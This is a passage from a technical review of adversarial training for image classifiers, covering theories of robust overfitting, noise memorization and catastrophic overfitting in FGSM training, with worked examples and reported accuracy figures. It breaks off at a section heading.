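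Another gap comes from the order of the limits. The approximation theorem holds the training time T fixed as the width m grows, while the fading argument lets time go to infinity. An approximation error of T/m, for example, would vanish for every fixed T as m grows, but would eventually become large in any particular network as training continued. For ordinary training, Hou and colleagues cite a result that controls the error at all times at once. Fu and Wang do not prove such a result for adversarial training, so a real wide network could leave the linearized path before the effect of the attacks fades.

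The predicted end state also does not match the original experiments. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the overfitted network kept a robust accuracy of almost 49%, far above the few percent of Fu and Wang's plain-kernel networks. If the network were turning into an ordinary one, its clean error should also have moved toward the roughly 4% that ordinary networks reach, but it barely changed. On ImageNet, the loss of robustness was closer to the prediction, but clean error rose when it should have fallen.

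Longer training might in principle complete the change, but when Dong, Liu and Shang trained a large network for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust error eventually began to fall again.

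## 2023–2025: networks that memorize noise to resist attacks

Robust overfitting usually leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, and neither the stability bounds nor the theory of infinitely wide networks explains why. Li and Li made this their main question. They use "clean generalization and robust overfitting" to describe a network whose clean test error and robust training error both approach zero as the inputs get larger, while its robust test error does not. In this report's terms, such a network has a large robust generalization gap at the end of training, whether or not its robustness peaked earlier.

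They first showed that a network with this combination of errors can need far fewer parameters than a fully robust one. They then proved that gradient descent leads to such a network in a simplified model that, unlike a fixed kernel, learns features.

### A classifier that stores its training labels

Take an ordinary classifier g that is accurate on clean images but easy to attack. Around each training image xᵢ, draw a ball containing every image the attacker could reach from xᵢ. (For the usual limit on each pixel value, this "ball" is a box.) The new classifier is

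f(x) = yᵢ if x is in the ball around xᵢ, and g(x) otherwise

An attack on a training image never leaves that image's ball, so it always fails. New clean images almost always fall outside every ball, where g classifies them correctly. Attacked versions of new images also fall outside the balls, so attacks that fool g still work.

The construction requires images from different classes to be more than 2ε apart, so that the ε-balls around them do not overlap. CIFAR-10 meets this condition easily. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a minimum distance of about 0.21 between classes, on pixel values from 0 to 1, while 2ε is 0.063 at a budget of 8/255.

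To build f as a ReLU network, Li and Li needed a part that checks whether x is in a given ball. For an ℓ2 attack, the squared distance from x to the ball's center xᵢ is a sum of D squares, where D is the number of input values. A small ReLU network can approximate each square, and two more units convert the sum into a signal that indicates whether x is in the ball. Doing this for N training images takes Õ(ND) parameters, which means about ND, ignoring logarithmic factors.

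| Classifier | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Accurate on clean images | poly(D), by assumption |
| Also resists attacks on the training images | poly(D) + Õ(ND) |
| Resists attacks on new images, in the worst case | Exponential in D |

For CIFAR-10, ND is about 154 million, but real networks can fit the training data robustly with fewer parameters. In Li and Li's experiments, a WideResNet-34-10 with about 46 million parameters reached 99.57% robust accuracy on its training images.

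The exponential figure comes from a dataset of exponentially many points spread along a flat piece of g's decision boundary, at least 2ε apart. Each point lies very slightly to one side of the boundary, and the sides are chosen arbitrarily. A clean classifier only has to check which side a point is on. An attacker can push any point across the boundary, so a robust classifier has to store a separate label for each location, which takes exponentially many parameters.

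This proves that some datasets require enormous networks, but image datasets may not be among them. Even if one classifier needs fewer parameters than another, gradient descent may not find it.

### Overfitted networks that stay robust

Shi and colleagues proved a more hopeful result. A network can fit every attacked training image and still be robust on new ones under these conditions:

- Images from different classes are at least 2ε apart.
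- Any two training images are more than 6ε apart, even if they belong to the same class.
- The probability of each label varies smoothly with the image, with k derivatives, and always differs from 50% by more than ζ.
- The distribution of images is not too uneven.

About N + ζ^(−D/k) parameters are then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Infinitely many networks of this size minimize the adversarial training loss and keep robust error on new images within a constant times N(cε)^D of the lowest possible value, where c can be as close to 4 as we like.

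The 4 in N(4ε)^D comes from wrong training labels. A network that fits an attacked image with a wrong label must output that label throughout a box of side 2ε. Clean images are misclassified only if they fall inside this box, but an attacker can push any image within 2ε of the training image into it, so the attack succeeds throughout a box of side 4ε. Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order, N(4ε)^D, for every network of this size that minimizes the loss, if some labels are noisy. Some robust generalization gap is therefore unavoidable in their setting, but N(4ε)^D is practically zero for CIFAR-10, so this cannot be the gap people observe.

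The parameter count is also reasonable only for extremely smooth problems. It includes the term ζ^(−D/k), which is about 10³⁰⁷ for CIFAR-10 when ζ = 0.1 and k = 10. This term is exponential in D unless k grows with D, so the theorem does not conflict with Li and Li's worst case. Both results are about which networks exist, and Shi and colleagues left open how training could find the good ones.

### One signal patch among noise patches

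To study what networks learn in training, Li and Li used images made of several patches with d values each. One patch contains the class signal ysv, where y is the label (+1 or −1), s is the length of the signal, and v is a fixed unit vector. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at right angles to v. Each noise patch has length about σ√d, which is less than s. In a photo of a cat, for example, the signal patch could show the whiskers and the noise patches could show an uninformative background.

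The network has two layers, and training changes only the filters wᵣ in the first. In the simplest case, its output is

f(x) = Σᵣ Σⱼ (wᵣ·xⱼ)³

where xⱼ is the j-th patch. The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. The attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along v, so the best attack shrinks the signal from s to s − ε.

The margin yf(x) then has two parts:

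clean image: s³U + M

attacked image: (s − ε)³U + M

U is the sum of (wᵣ·v)³ over the filters and measures how well the network has learned the signal. M is the contribution of the image's noise patches. In the theorem, ε is so close to s that an attack leaves less than about 1/√d of the signal.

### The three phases of training

In the first phase, the network learns the signal. If u is the largest value of wᵣ·v, each training step increases it by an amount proportional to s³u². The filter that starts with the largest value therefore pulls ahead faster and faster. This phase ends when u is about 1/s. By then s³U is about 1, which is enough to classify clean images correctly.

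Growth then stalls. Clean images barely change the weights because their loss is already small. Attacked images still have a high loss, but their effect on u is proportional to (s − ε)³. If the attack leaves a tenth of the signal, this effect is a thousand times weaker than that of a clean image with the same loss. In a linear network it would be only ten times weaker. Li and Li chose a nonlinear network partly because earlier work had shown that linear models can become robust in similar settings.

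In the third phase, the network memorizes noise. The attack does not change the noise patches, so the network can also use them to fit the attacked images. At each step, a filter's response z to the noise in one image grows by an amount proportional to (σ²d/N)z². This growth is slow because the noise is weaker than the signal and each noise pattern occurs in only one of the N images. The times that Li and Li derive for the two phases imply that memorizing the noise takes about N(s/(σ√d))³ times as many steps as learning the signal. For 1,000 images and noise half as long as the signal, this ratio is 8,000.

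In their main theorem, they prove that after a number of steps polynomial in d, with high probability, U is of order 1/s³ and M is of order 1 for every training image. As d grows, clean test error and robust training error both approach zero, but robust test error is at least ½ minus a vanishing term, which is no better than guessing between the two classes.

A small example shows how all three can be true. Suppose the signal adds 3 to the margin of a clean image, and the memorized noise adds 3 to the margin of its own training image. The noise in a new image is unrelated to the memorized noise, so it adds or subtracts a small amount, say 0.1. An attack that leaves a tenth of the signal reduces the signal's contribution to 0.003.

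| Image | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, clean | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training, attacked | 0.003 | 3 | 3.003 |
| New, clean | 3 | +0.1 or −0.1 | 3.1 or 2.9 |
| New, attacked | 0.003 | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.103 or −0.097 |

The network withstands the attack on its training images only because it recognizes their backgrounds. On new images, the outcome depends on chance.

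### The simulation

Li and Li tested the theorem on synthetic data with 20 training images, each with one signal patch and one noise patch of 100 values. They trained ten filters for 100 steps. The signal and noise measurements went through the three phases, and the trained network had these accuracies:

| | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 98.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 17.5% |

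However, the simulation set both s and ε to 10, so an attack could erase the signal completely. Two images with the same noise but opposite labels would become identical, and no classifier could get both right. Robust accuracy on new images therefore could not exceed 50%. The simulation shows that the network memorizes noise, but not that it misses an available robust solution. Erasing the signal alone would leave accuracy at about 50%, so the PGD attack in the test must have done something more to lower it to 17.5%.

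The theorem keeps ε slightly below s. Because s − ε is then positive, a network with a single filter pointing along v would resist every attack the theorem allows. The need for exponentially many parameters therefore cannot explain why training fails in this model, so the two halves of the paper give separate explanations.

### Evidence from image networks

Li and Li also trained networks of different sizes on real images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, small versions of the LeNet-5 network always predicted the same class and had 11.70% robust accuracy on the training images. Ordinary training gave accurate clean classifiers at the same sizes. At 12 times the smallest size, robust training accuracy jumped to 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the change was more gradual:

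| Width of WideResNet-34 | Robust accuracy on training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% |
| 2 | 79.82% |
| 5 | 97.37% |
| 10 | 99.57% |

These results support the claim that resisting attacks on the training images takes more capacity than classifying clean ones. As the networks grew, the robust generalization gap stayed large at first but narrowed at the largest sizes. Those sizes were far below exponential in D, so the results don't suggest that real images are close to the worst case.

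Li and Li also looked for the balls in trained networks by measuring the steepest slope of the loss within various distances of the training images. The loss was fairly flat within the training budget and much steeper outside it, as in their construction. This is weak evidence of memorization because any successful adversarial training flattens the loss around the training images.

More tellingly, the loss within the perturbation budget became steeper around new CIFAR-10 images during training, while it became flatter around the training images. However, these runs lasted only 15 epochs and used a cyclic learning rate. Robust accuracy on new images usually peaks near the end of such a schedule, so the steepening probably began well before any robust overfitting.

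Li and Li connected slope to robustness with a bound. With high probability, robust test loss is at most robust training loss plus a constant times

N^(−1/(D+2)) × (average steepest slope within the budget around new images)

For CIFAR-10, the first factor is 0.996, so extra training images barely tighten the bound. The bound depends almost entirely on the slope, and it does not predict how the slope changes during training.

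### How much depends on the attack

The proof depends on the attacker being unable to change the noise patches. In the theory, the noise is much shorter than the signal when d is large, and the attack budget ε is almost as long as the signal. An attacker with the same budget who could change every patch could therefore reverse all the noise in a training image and still have enough budget left to remove most of the signal. The reversed noise would then count against the correct label, and the network would misclassify the image. The proof establishes low robust training error only against the restricted attack, whereas PGD can change any pixel.

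The size of the attack matters just as much. In the example above, an attack that halved the signal would reduce the signal's contribution from 3 to 0.375. That is still more than the 0.1 from the noise, so the network would classify new images correctly under attack despite having memorized the training noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for Vision Transformers trained on similar data, robust test error is also low when the attack is sufficiently smaller than the signal.

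It is unclear which case describes photographs. The two classes in Li and Li's model are 2s apart, so an attack of nearly s almost reaches the midpoint between them. On CIFAR-10, an attack of 8/255 covers only about 30% of the distance to the midpoint between the closest images of different classes. But a network may rely on features much fainter than the full difference between two images, and an attack of this size could erase them.

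Fu and Wang also objected that the theory covers only shallow networks and does not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. The second objection is more serious for a theory of robust overfitting, because the theorem gives robust test error at the end of training but does not show that the error was ever lower. In the simulation, robust accuracy on new images could never have been above 50%.

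This mechanism could in principle make robust accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose that, at the end of the first phase, the noise in a new image changed the margin by only 0.001. An attacked image would then have a margin of 0.003 plus or minus 0.001, and the network would classify it correctly. Memorization would later raise the noise term to 0.1 and destroy this robustness, while clean accuracy stayed high. To explain robust overfitting this way, someone would have to prove that the noise term is that small after the first phase, under an attack that can change the whole image.

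The theorem also overestimates the loss of robustness. In the theorem, the network ends up doing no better than guessing under attack, whereas overfitted networks on CIFAR-10 keep much of their robustness. If networks memorize noise in this way, they probably do it for only some images.

### When the same kind of network becomes robust

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) studies a closely related model in which adversarial training succeeds. Each class has a robust feature, which is much larger than ε but appears in only a few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is no larger than about ε but appears in many.

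Ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features because there are so many of them. Adversarial training starts the same way, but once the network relies on these features, the attack cancels them and they stop growing. The robust features keep growing because an attack can remove only a small part of them. Robust error ends up near zero on both training and new images.

In a simulation with ε = 1.2, each image had one robust patch of size 2 and 15 non-robust patches of size 1. Robust test accuracy stayed at zero until about step 150 and then began to rise. The theorem covers a one-step attack, and Li and Li left multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

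Both models use two-layer convolutional networks and patches with noise, so they differ mainly in what remains after an attack. The network learns a large feature if one survives, but if the attack nearly erases the only feature, the network can fit the attacked images only by memorizing their noise. Neither theorem describes robust accuracy that rises and then falls.

A real dataset may contain images of both kinds. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyzes such a mixture, in which some training images are "unlearnable". The network learns the useful feature but also memorizes the noise in at least one unlearnable image. Robust training error approaches zero, while robust test error is again at least ½ − o(1). This result is closer to the idea that a network first learns general features and then memorizes hard examples, but the theorem still describes only the final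 weights.

A mixture might also explain why robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget ε grows. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorizing them, and that a larger budget makes them harder to learn. In the patch model, increasing ε would nearly erase the signal in more images, so the network would have more noise to memorize. Nobody has yet derived how robust test accuracy would then change during training.

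## 2022–2026: catastrophic overfitting as a learned shortcut

Several accounts of catastrophic overfitting published since 2022 describe a shortcut that lowers the training loss without making the network robust. Memorized noise has the same effect in Li and Li's patch model.

These accounts try to explain why training makes the loss locally nonlinear when it could instead lower the FGSM loss by making the network robust. The account based on local linearity left this question open.

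### What a bend makes possible

Suppose every image contains a cue equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and an attacker can change it by up to 1.5. The network predicts the first class when its score is positive. If the score equals the cue, FGSM makes the prediction wrong by moving the cue from 1 to −0.5, so the cue is of little use under attack.

Now let the score follow straight lines between these points, with the opposite sign for negative cues:

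| Cue | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

At a cue of 1, the score is 2.5 and falls as the cue increases. FGSM therefore moves the cue up to 2.5, where the score is 3, making the correct prediction more confident. Moving the cue down to −0.5 would have given a score of −3. PGD with small steps finds that point from about a third of random starts, so a few restarts are usually enough to reach it.

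The bend lets the network use a cue that a working attack would have erased. It also produces training images whose loss decreases when they are attacked. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* found such images shortly before collapse. But the example does not explain how training gets from the straight line to the bent one.

### Inducing collapse with an added feature

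Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed an explanation after finding a way to cause collapse on purpose. They added a fixed pattern for each class to that class's images:

x̃ = x + βv(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y. Its largest entry has size 1, so β measures the strength of the added feature on the same scale as the attack budget ε. The pattern makes ordinary classification easy.

They trained an 18-layer network on modified CIFAR-10 images with FGSM. On the original images, training is stable at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. On the modified images, the result depended on β:

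| Strength of the added feature | Result at ε = 4/255 or 6/255 |
|---|---|
| Much smaller than ε | Stable, as on the original images |
| Slightly larger than ε | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Much larger than ε | Stable, because the feature survives the attack |

In the middle case, the feature is useful but not robust enough by itself. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, for example, an attack can remove three quarters of it. PGD training on the same images did not collapse, so a robust solution existed and FGSM training caused the failure. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found similar results on other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

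To find out which features the network was using, it was tested on the modified images, the original images, and images with patterns from the wrong classes. A network that relies only on the patterns does very well on the modified images and fails on the images with wrong-class patterns. Before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used both the patterns and the original content of the images, as the PGD-trained network did, but afterwards it relied on the patterns.

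They proposed that collapse happens in three stages:

1. FGSM weakens the added feature, so the network has to combine it with features of the original images that are more robust but harder to learn.
2. Combining these features makes the loss more curved.
3. The curvature makes FGSM ineffective. The network no longer needs the harder features and falls back on the easy one.

Harder features can bring curvature. For example, suppose the label depends on whether two inputs, b and c, have the same sign. No linear function can compute this, but the product bc can. Its gradient is (c, b), which changes from point to point.

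The measurements are consistent with this order of events. Curvature rose early in both FGSM and PGD training, but it increased sharply only in FGSM training, at the time of the collapse. PGD still works when the loss is moderately curved, so a PGD-trained network has no benefit from curving it further.

This is the most complete causal account of catastrophic overfitting so far, and the experimenters controlled its first cause. But nobody has derived all three stages for an image network or calculated how much curvature the second stage must produce before the third can begin.

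### Labels hidden in the perturbation

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found a shortcut in the perturbation. They gave each image a random label, ran FGSM as if that label were correct, and checked whether the network then predicted it. FGSM tries to make the network less likely to predict the label it is given, so a network without catastrophic overfitting should predict the random label less than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. After catastrophic overfitting, the rate reached about 40% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255.

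The bent score in the example above behaves in the same way. If an image with a cue of 1 is given the second class as its label, FGSM is meant to raise the score, but the slope at 1 leads it to lower the cue to −0.5, where the score is −3. The network then predicts the second class, which is the label FGSM was meant to move it away from.

He and colleagues call this self-fitting, because the network learns to recognize information that its own gradient puts into the perturbation. Self-fitting explains how FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, as in one collapsed network where FGSM accuracy was 99.3% and clean accuracy was 75.9%.

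It is less clear that self-fitting starts the collapse. The random-label rate kept rising in later epochs, after robustness was lost. At 8/255, it stayed far below FGSM accuracy, so the perturbation usually could not override the content of the image. The perturbation may only need to reinforce what the network already detects in the image.

Pan offers a competing description, in which the training attack becomes a "no-op" after collapse and the network effectively trains on clean images. This would explain why clean accuracy rises at 8/255. But if the perturbation had no effect, its size should matter little. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, reported these results for plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, where every network ended with no robustness at all:

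| Training budget | Clean accuracy after collapse |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.3% |
| 12/255 | 79.9% |
| 16/255 | 72.7% |
| 32/255 | 65.5% |

Larger perturbations left the network worse at classifying clean images, which is more consistent with self-fitting than with Pan's description. That description may still be approximately right at small perturbation budgets, where the perturbation carries a weaker signal.

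### One channel, or a few

He et al. then looked for the part of the network that detects the perturbation. The first layer of their ResNet-18 has 64 channels, each applying one filter across the image. Removing the channel whose output varied most reduced FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network without catastrophic overfitting, removing the most variable channel lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

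The channel explains why the collapsed network resisted FGSM, but removing it left PGD accuracy close to zero. When training continued without the channel, robustness returned quickly and collapse came later. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) had already used a similar repair, switching to PGD training for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The quick recovery suggests that a collapsed network retains much of what robustness requires.

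From the same perspective, He and colleagues looked for collapse in multi-step training. At a budget of 16/255, they found it with PGD step sizes of 12/255 or more, and adding steps did not prevent it. Collapse also occurred when they added an FGSM step after a seven-step PGD attack. A better starting point therefore does not prevent the network from learning to extract information from the final step.

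In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) questioned how neatly the channels divide, arguing that high-variance channels can also carry information about the image. They instead looked for channels whose output changed most between clean and attacked images. Masking a few of these let a collapsed network classify many attacked images correctly, but every mask lowered accuracy on clean images. They computed the attacks on the unmasked network, so the test does not show that the masked network would resist attacks computed on it.

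Zhao and colleagues' training experiments are more informative because they worked in both directions on unmodified images. The standard method collapsed with a training budget of 12/255. A penalty on activation differences prevented the collapse when applied at the second of five points in the network, but not at any of the other four.

The same method was stable at 8/255, but enlarging the differences in the 10% of channels that responded most to the attack caused a collapse. Using 1% of the channels was not enough, and using 20% stopped the network from learning. The added training term also required the network to classify attacked images correctly without the selected channels. The term therefore built much of the shortcut directly, so the experiment does not explain why normal FGSM training would build one.

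### Distortion in the early layers

Lin and colleagues tested where in a deep network catastrophic overfitting begins by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, using FGSM with a random start. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. A large change in the loss meant the layer had become sensitive.

At peak robustness, the early layers were less sensitive than the later ones. When the collapse began, the early layers changed first, and they ended up the most distorted. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify a signal, nearly tripled. Anything the early layers amplify is passed on to every later layer.

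They then removed weights from a collapsed network without retraining it:

| Weights removed from layers 1 to 5 | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 26% | About 0% |
| Largest 10% | About 4% | 2.65% |
| Smallest weights | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Removing the largest weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that large early weights form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defend against FGSM but not against PGD. The sharp fall in FGSM accuracy supports the claim that these weights defend against FGSM. PGD accuracy recovered only slightly, so the experiment gives little evidence that the network would be robust without the shortcuts. Removing 10% of the largest weights also damages a network in many other ways.

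Their repair perturbs the weights during training, most strongly in the early layers, so that the network cannot depend on just a few weights. At 16/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 15.69% and increased training time by about 7%. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent collapse, and perturbing all layers equally lowered clean accuracy considerably.

Lin and colleagues also gave an upper bound on the error of a network with perturbed weights. The bound grows when the loss is more sensitive to those perturbations, which is a general reason to prefer networks with less sensitive weights. It does not explain catastrophic overfitting, because it does not distinguish FGSM from PGD training.

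### Collapse as a weak backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears, then predicts that class. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding perturbations to all the training images without changing their labels. The network learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images.

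In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of unlearnable data. FGSM perturbations act as a weak trigger, so the network still learns something from the images.

If this is right, perturbations for the same class should have something in common. To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and added a penalty that pushed new directions away from the average. The table shows the final accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

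| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Same, with the penalty | 73.34% | 44.15% | 21.00% | 14.76% |

The penalty also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second training method. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the evidence is indirect, because the penalty could also work by making the attacks more varied. The penalty's printed formula contains the sign of the gradient. The sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so the penalty can change the weights only if some smooth function replaces it, and the effect may depend on that substitute.

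Other measurements in the paper fit the backdoor interpretation less well. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a stable network but overlapped completely after collapse, whereas a strong class trigger should have kept them apart. Zhao and colleagues infer that a second pathway has come to dominate the gradient and that the shared trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. A simpler possibility is that the network processes each perturbation together with its image, so perturbations with the same label do not need to look alike.

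The comparison suggested useful repairs. After a collapse, one epoch of ordinary training on clean images made FGSM training stable again, although collapse tended to recur. Retraining the whole network worked in all three runs, while retraining only the early layers failed in all three. Resetting the early layers to random values and training the rest also worked every time, which suggests that the shortcut depended on those layers. But with a different FGSM method, this last repair worked in only one of three runs.

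As a more lasting fix, Zhao and colleagues penalized weights that were unusually far from their layer's average. This gave 22.70% accuracy under PGD-50 at 16/255, while an ordinary ℓ2 penalty failed to keep training stable. On unlearnable data, the same penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71% at a poisoning budget of 4/255, but accuracy reached only 46.57% at 8/255. The penalty's success in both settings makes a shared mechanism more plausible, though penalizing extreme weights could also help with two different problems.

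### One mechanism or several

Much of this evidence could describe the same shortcut at different levels. A few large early weights could form the channels that respond to FGSM perturbations, and strong responses in those channels would make the loss surface curve sharply. The Laplace filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their small network would be a simple example. A network that depends on such channels would also rely less on features shared between classes, which Wei and colleagues found had almost disappeared after collapse.

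The two accounts disagree mainly about where the label information comes from. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to an easy feature already in the image, while He and colleagues argue that the network puts it into the perturbation. The bent score uses a cue from the image and also makes FGSM's change to that cue reveal the label, so both can happen at once. Running the random-label test on networks trained with added patterns could show whether self-fitting appears before or after the network abandons the harder features.

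Removing channels or weights after collapse shows what the network was relying on, but not why it began to do so. Penalties applied before collapse come closer to testing the cause, though each one restricts the network in several ways. Adding a feature to the data gives the best evidence that a shortcut can cause collapse, because the training method stays the same.

### From added patterns to natural images

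The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in natural images could play the same role as the added patterns. But showing that added patterns can cause collapse does not rule out other causes, and models trained on CIFAR-10 collapse at larger perturbation budgets without any added pattern.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore also tried to prevent collapse by removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images with a low-pass filter. FGSM training became stable at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but still collapsed at 16/255. They suggested that features robust enough for the smaller budget were no longer robust at the larger one, so the network again had to learn more complex ones. This is direct evidence that natural image content affects collapse, but the filter removes many features at once, so the experiment does not show which of them, if any, acts as a shortcut.

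The two kinds of collapse also affect clean accuracy differently. An added pattern identifies the class almost perfectly, so a network that relies on it can correctly classify nearly every clean image with the pattern added. After a natural collapse, clean accuracy is well below that of an ordinary network, especially at large perturbation budgets. Any natural shortcut must therefore be less reliable than the added pattern or depend more on the perturbation.

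A closer test would be to identify a particular non-robust feature in natural images and vary its strength without changing the rest of each image. If the three-stage account is right, the budget at which collapse begins should change with that strength.

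## 2025–2026: concentrated gradients and drifting weights

Two recent accounts of catastrophic overfitting start from quantities measurable during training. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, examined the gradient that FGSM uses and linked catastrophic overfitting to gradients with a few dominant entries. Pan tracked the network's weights as catastrophic overfitting occurred and compared them with their running average.

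### Counting the inputs that matter

FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient entry is. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, most of the perturbation falls on pixels that have little effect on the loss. To measure this, Mehouachi and Jabari adapted the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron is spread out. For a gradient g with d entries, their version is

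PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

It is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and d when all entries have the same size.

The ratio also gives the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step. The dot product of g and sign(g) is ‖g‖₁, and sign(g) has length √d if no entry is zero, so

cos(g, sign(g)) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂) = √(PR₁/d)

Their other measure, the entropy gap, uses each entry's share of the total, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁:

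ΔH = Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ − (1/d) Σ log ρᵢ

The gap is zero when all the shares are equal and positive otherwise. The table compares two gradients with 100 entries.

| | Spread gradient | Concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the entries | All 1 | One of 10, the rest 0.1 |
| PR₁ | 100 | 3.9 |
| Angle between gradient and FGSM step | 0° | 79° |
| Entropy gap | 0 | 2.27 |

Concentration is harmful only when the loss is also curved, because FGSM is exact on a linear loss, however wide the angle. In the concentrated example, the large entry raises the loss by 10ε and the 99 small ones together raise it by 9.9ε, but the small entries contribute this much only if their signs stay the same throughout the box. When the loss is curved, a small entry can change sign close to the original image, and the step then moves that pixel the wrong way.

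During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began. The entropy gap also dropped, even though it is larger for the concentrated gradient in the table. Both can fall together if the gradient loses its smallest entries, which strongly affect the gap but barely affect PR₁. Mehouachi and Jabari describe these patterns as preliminary.

They also suggest why noise helps. They prove that adding random noise to a gradient usually raises PR₁ if the noise exceeds enough of the gradient's small entries. In the concentrated example, uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 raises PR₁ from 3.9 to about 6.8. However, a random start adds noise to the image rather than to the gradient, and the proof does not cover how noise in the image changes the gradient.

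### An attack between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Mehouachi and Jabari replaced the sign step with one that depends on a number p of at least 2:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖g‖_q is (Σ|gᵢ|^q)^(1/q). At p = 2, the step follows the gradient and has Euclidean length ε. As p grows, the step approaches FGSM's. They proved that lowering p never widens the angle between the step and the gradient. With p = 5, the concentrated example's large entry changes its pixel by 0.95ε and each small entry by 0.30ε, which reduces the angle from 79° to 67°. ZeroGrad, the method of Golgooni and colleagues, instead drops the small entries.

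No fixed p worked well everywhere. At a budget of 8/255, training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but gave only 20–40% robust accuracy. Training collapsed at p = 32 and above on CIFAR-10, and at 16 and above on CIFAR-100. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image, using the approximation

cos(angle) ≈ √(PR₁/d) · (1 + (q − 1)ΔH)

The method sets a target angle, usually 1% to 10% smaller than FGSM's, and solves for q. For the concentrated gradient, a 1% reduction gives p ≈ 34 and a 10% reduction gives p ≈ 4.4.

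The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a 28-layer network.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start | N-FGSM | Adaptive ℓp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At 16/255, the lead over N-FGSM was 12 points under PGD but 3.4 under AutoAttack, so much of the apparent gain was specific to PGD. Runs of 200 epochs did not collapse, but robust overfitting still occurred.

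The most informative comparison, by Mehouachi and Jabari, changed only the attack step. Both versions used a random start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the step. On CIFAR-10, one of three runs with the FGSM step collapsed, while all three with the adaptive step were stable. But without the random start and the penalty, training with the adaptive step collapsed late on CIFAR-100, at a setting that was safe on CIFAR-10.

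### Does concentration cause the collapse?

Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. In the example with 100 inputs, the FGSM perturbation has length 10ε, and the p = 5 perturbation has length 3.1ε. Even p ≈ 34 reduces the length to about 8.6ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown that plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step can avoid collapse at 8/255. Training with FGSM steps shortened to match the ℓp perturbations would show how much the change of direction contributes.

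The account began from the observation that ℓ2 training did not collapse, but that run used a budget of 32/255, or about 0.13, far smaller than the Euclidean length of an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is about 1.74. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that one-step ℓ2 training collapses at a budget of around 2, and at 1.5 if they add a class pattern to the images. An ℓ2 step points exactly along the gradient, so collapse cannot require a wide angle between the step and the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also reports collapse under a limit on the number of pixels the attacker may change, and attributes it to one-step attacks that choose the wrong pixels. All these cases involve a poor one-step attack, and a concentrated gradient is only one way to produce such an attack.

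The theory also describes only the attack and does not show why FGSM training would concentrate the gradient. To derive the ℓp step, Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss curves upward throughout the permitted region, so that its maximum lies on the edge. But Wong and colleagues found that PGD often settles well inside the box when it attacks a collapsed network, which suggests that the assumption fails after a collapse.

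### Following the weights through a collapse

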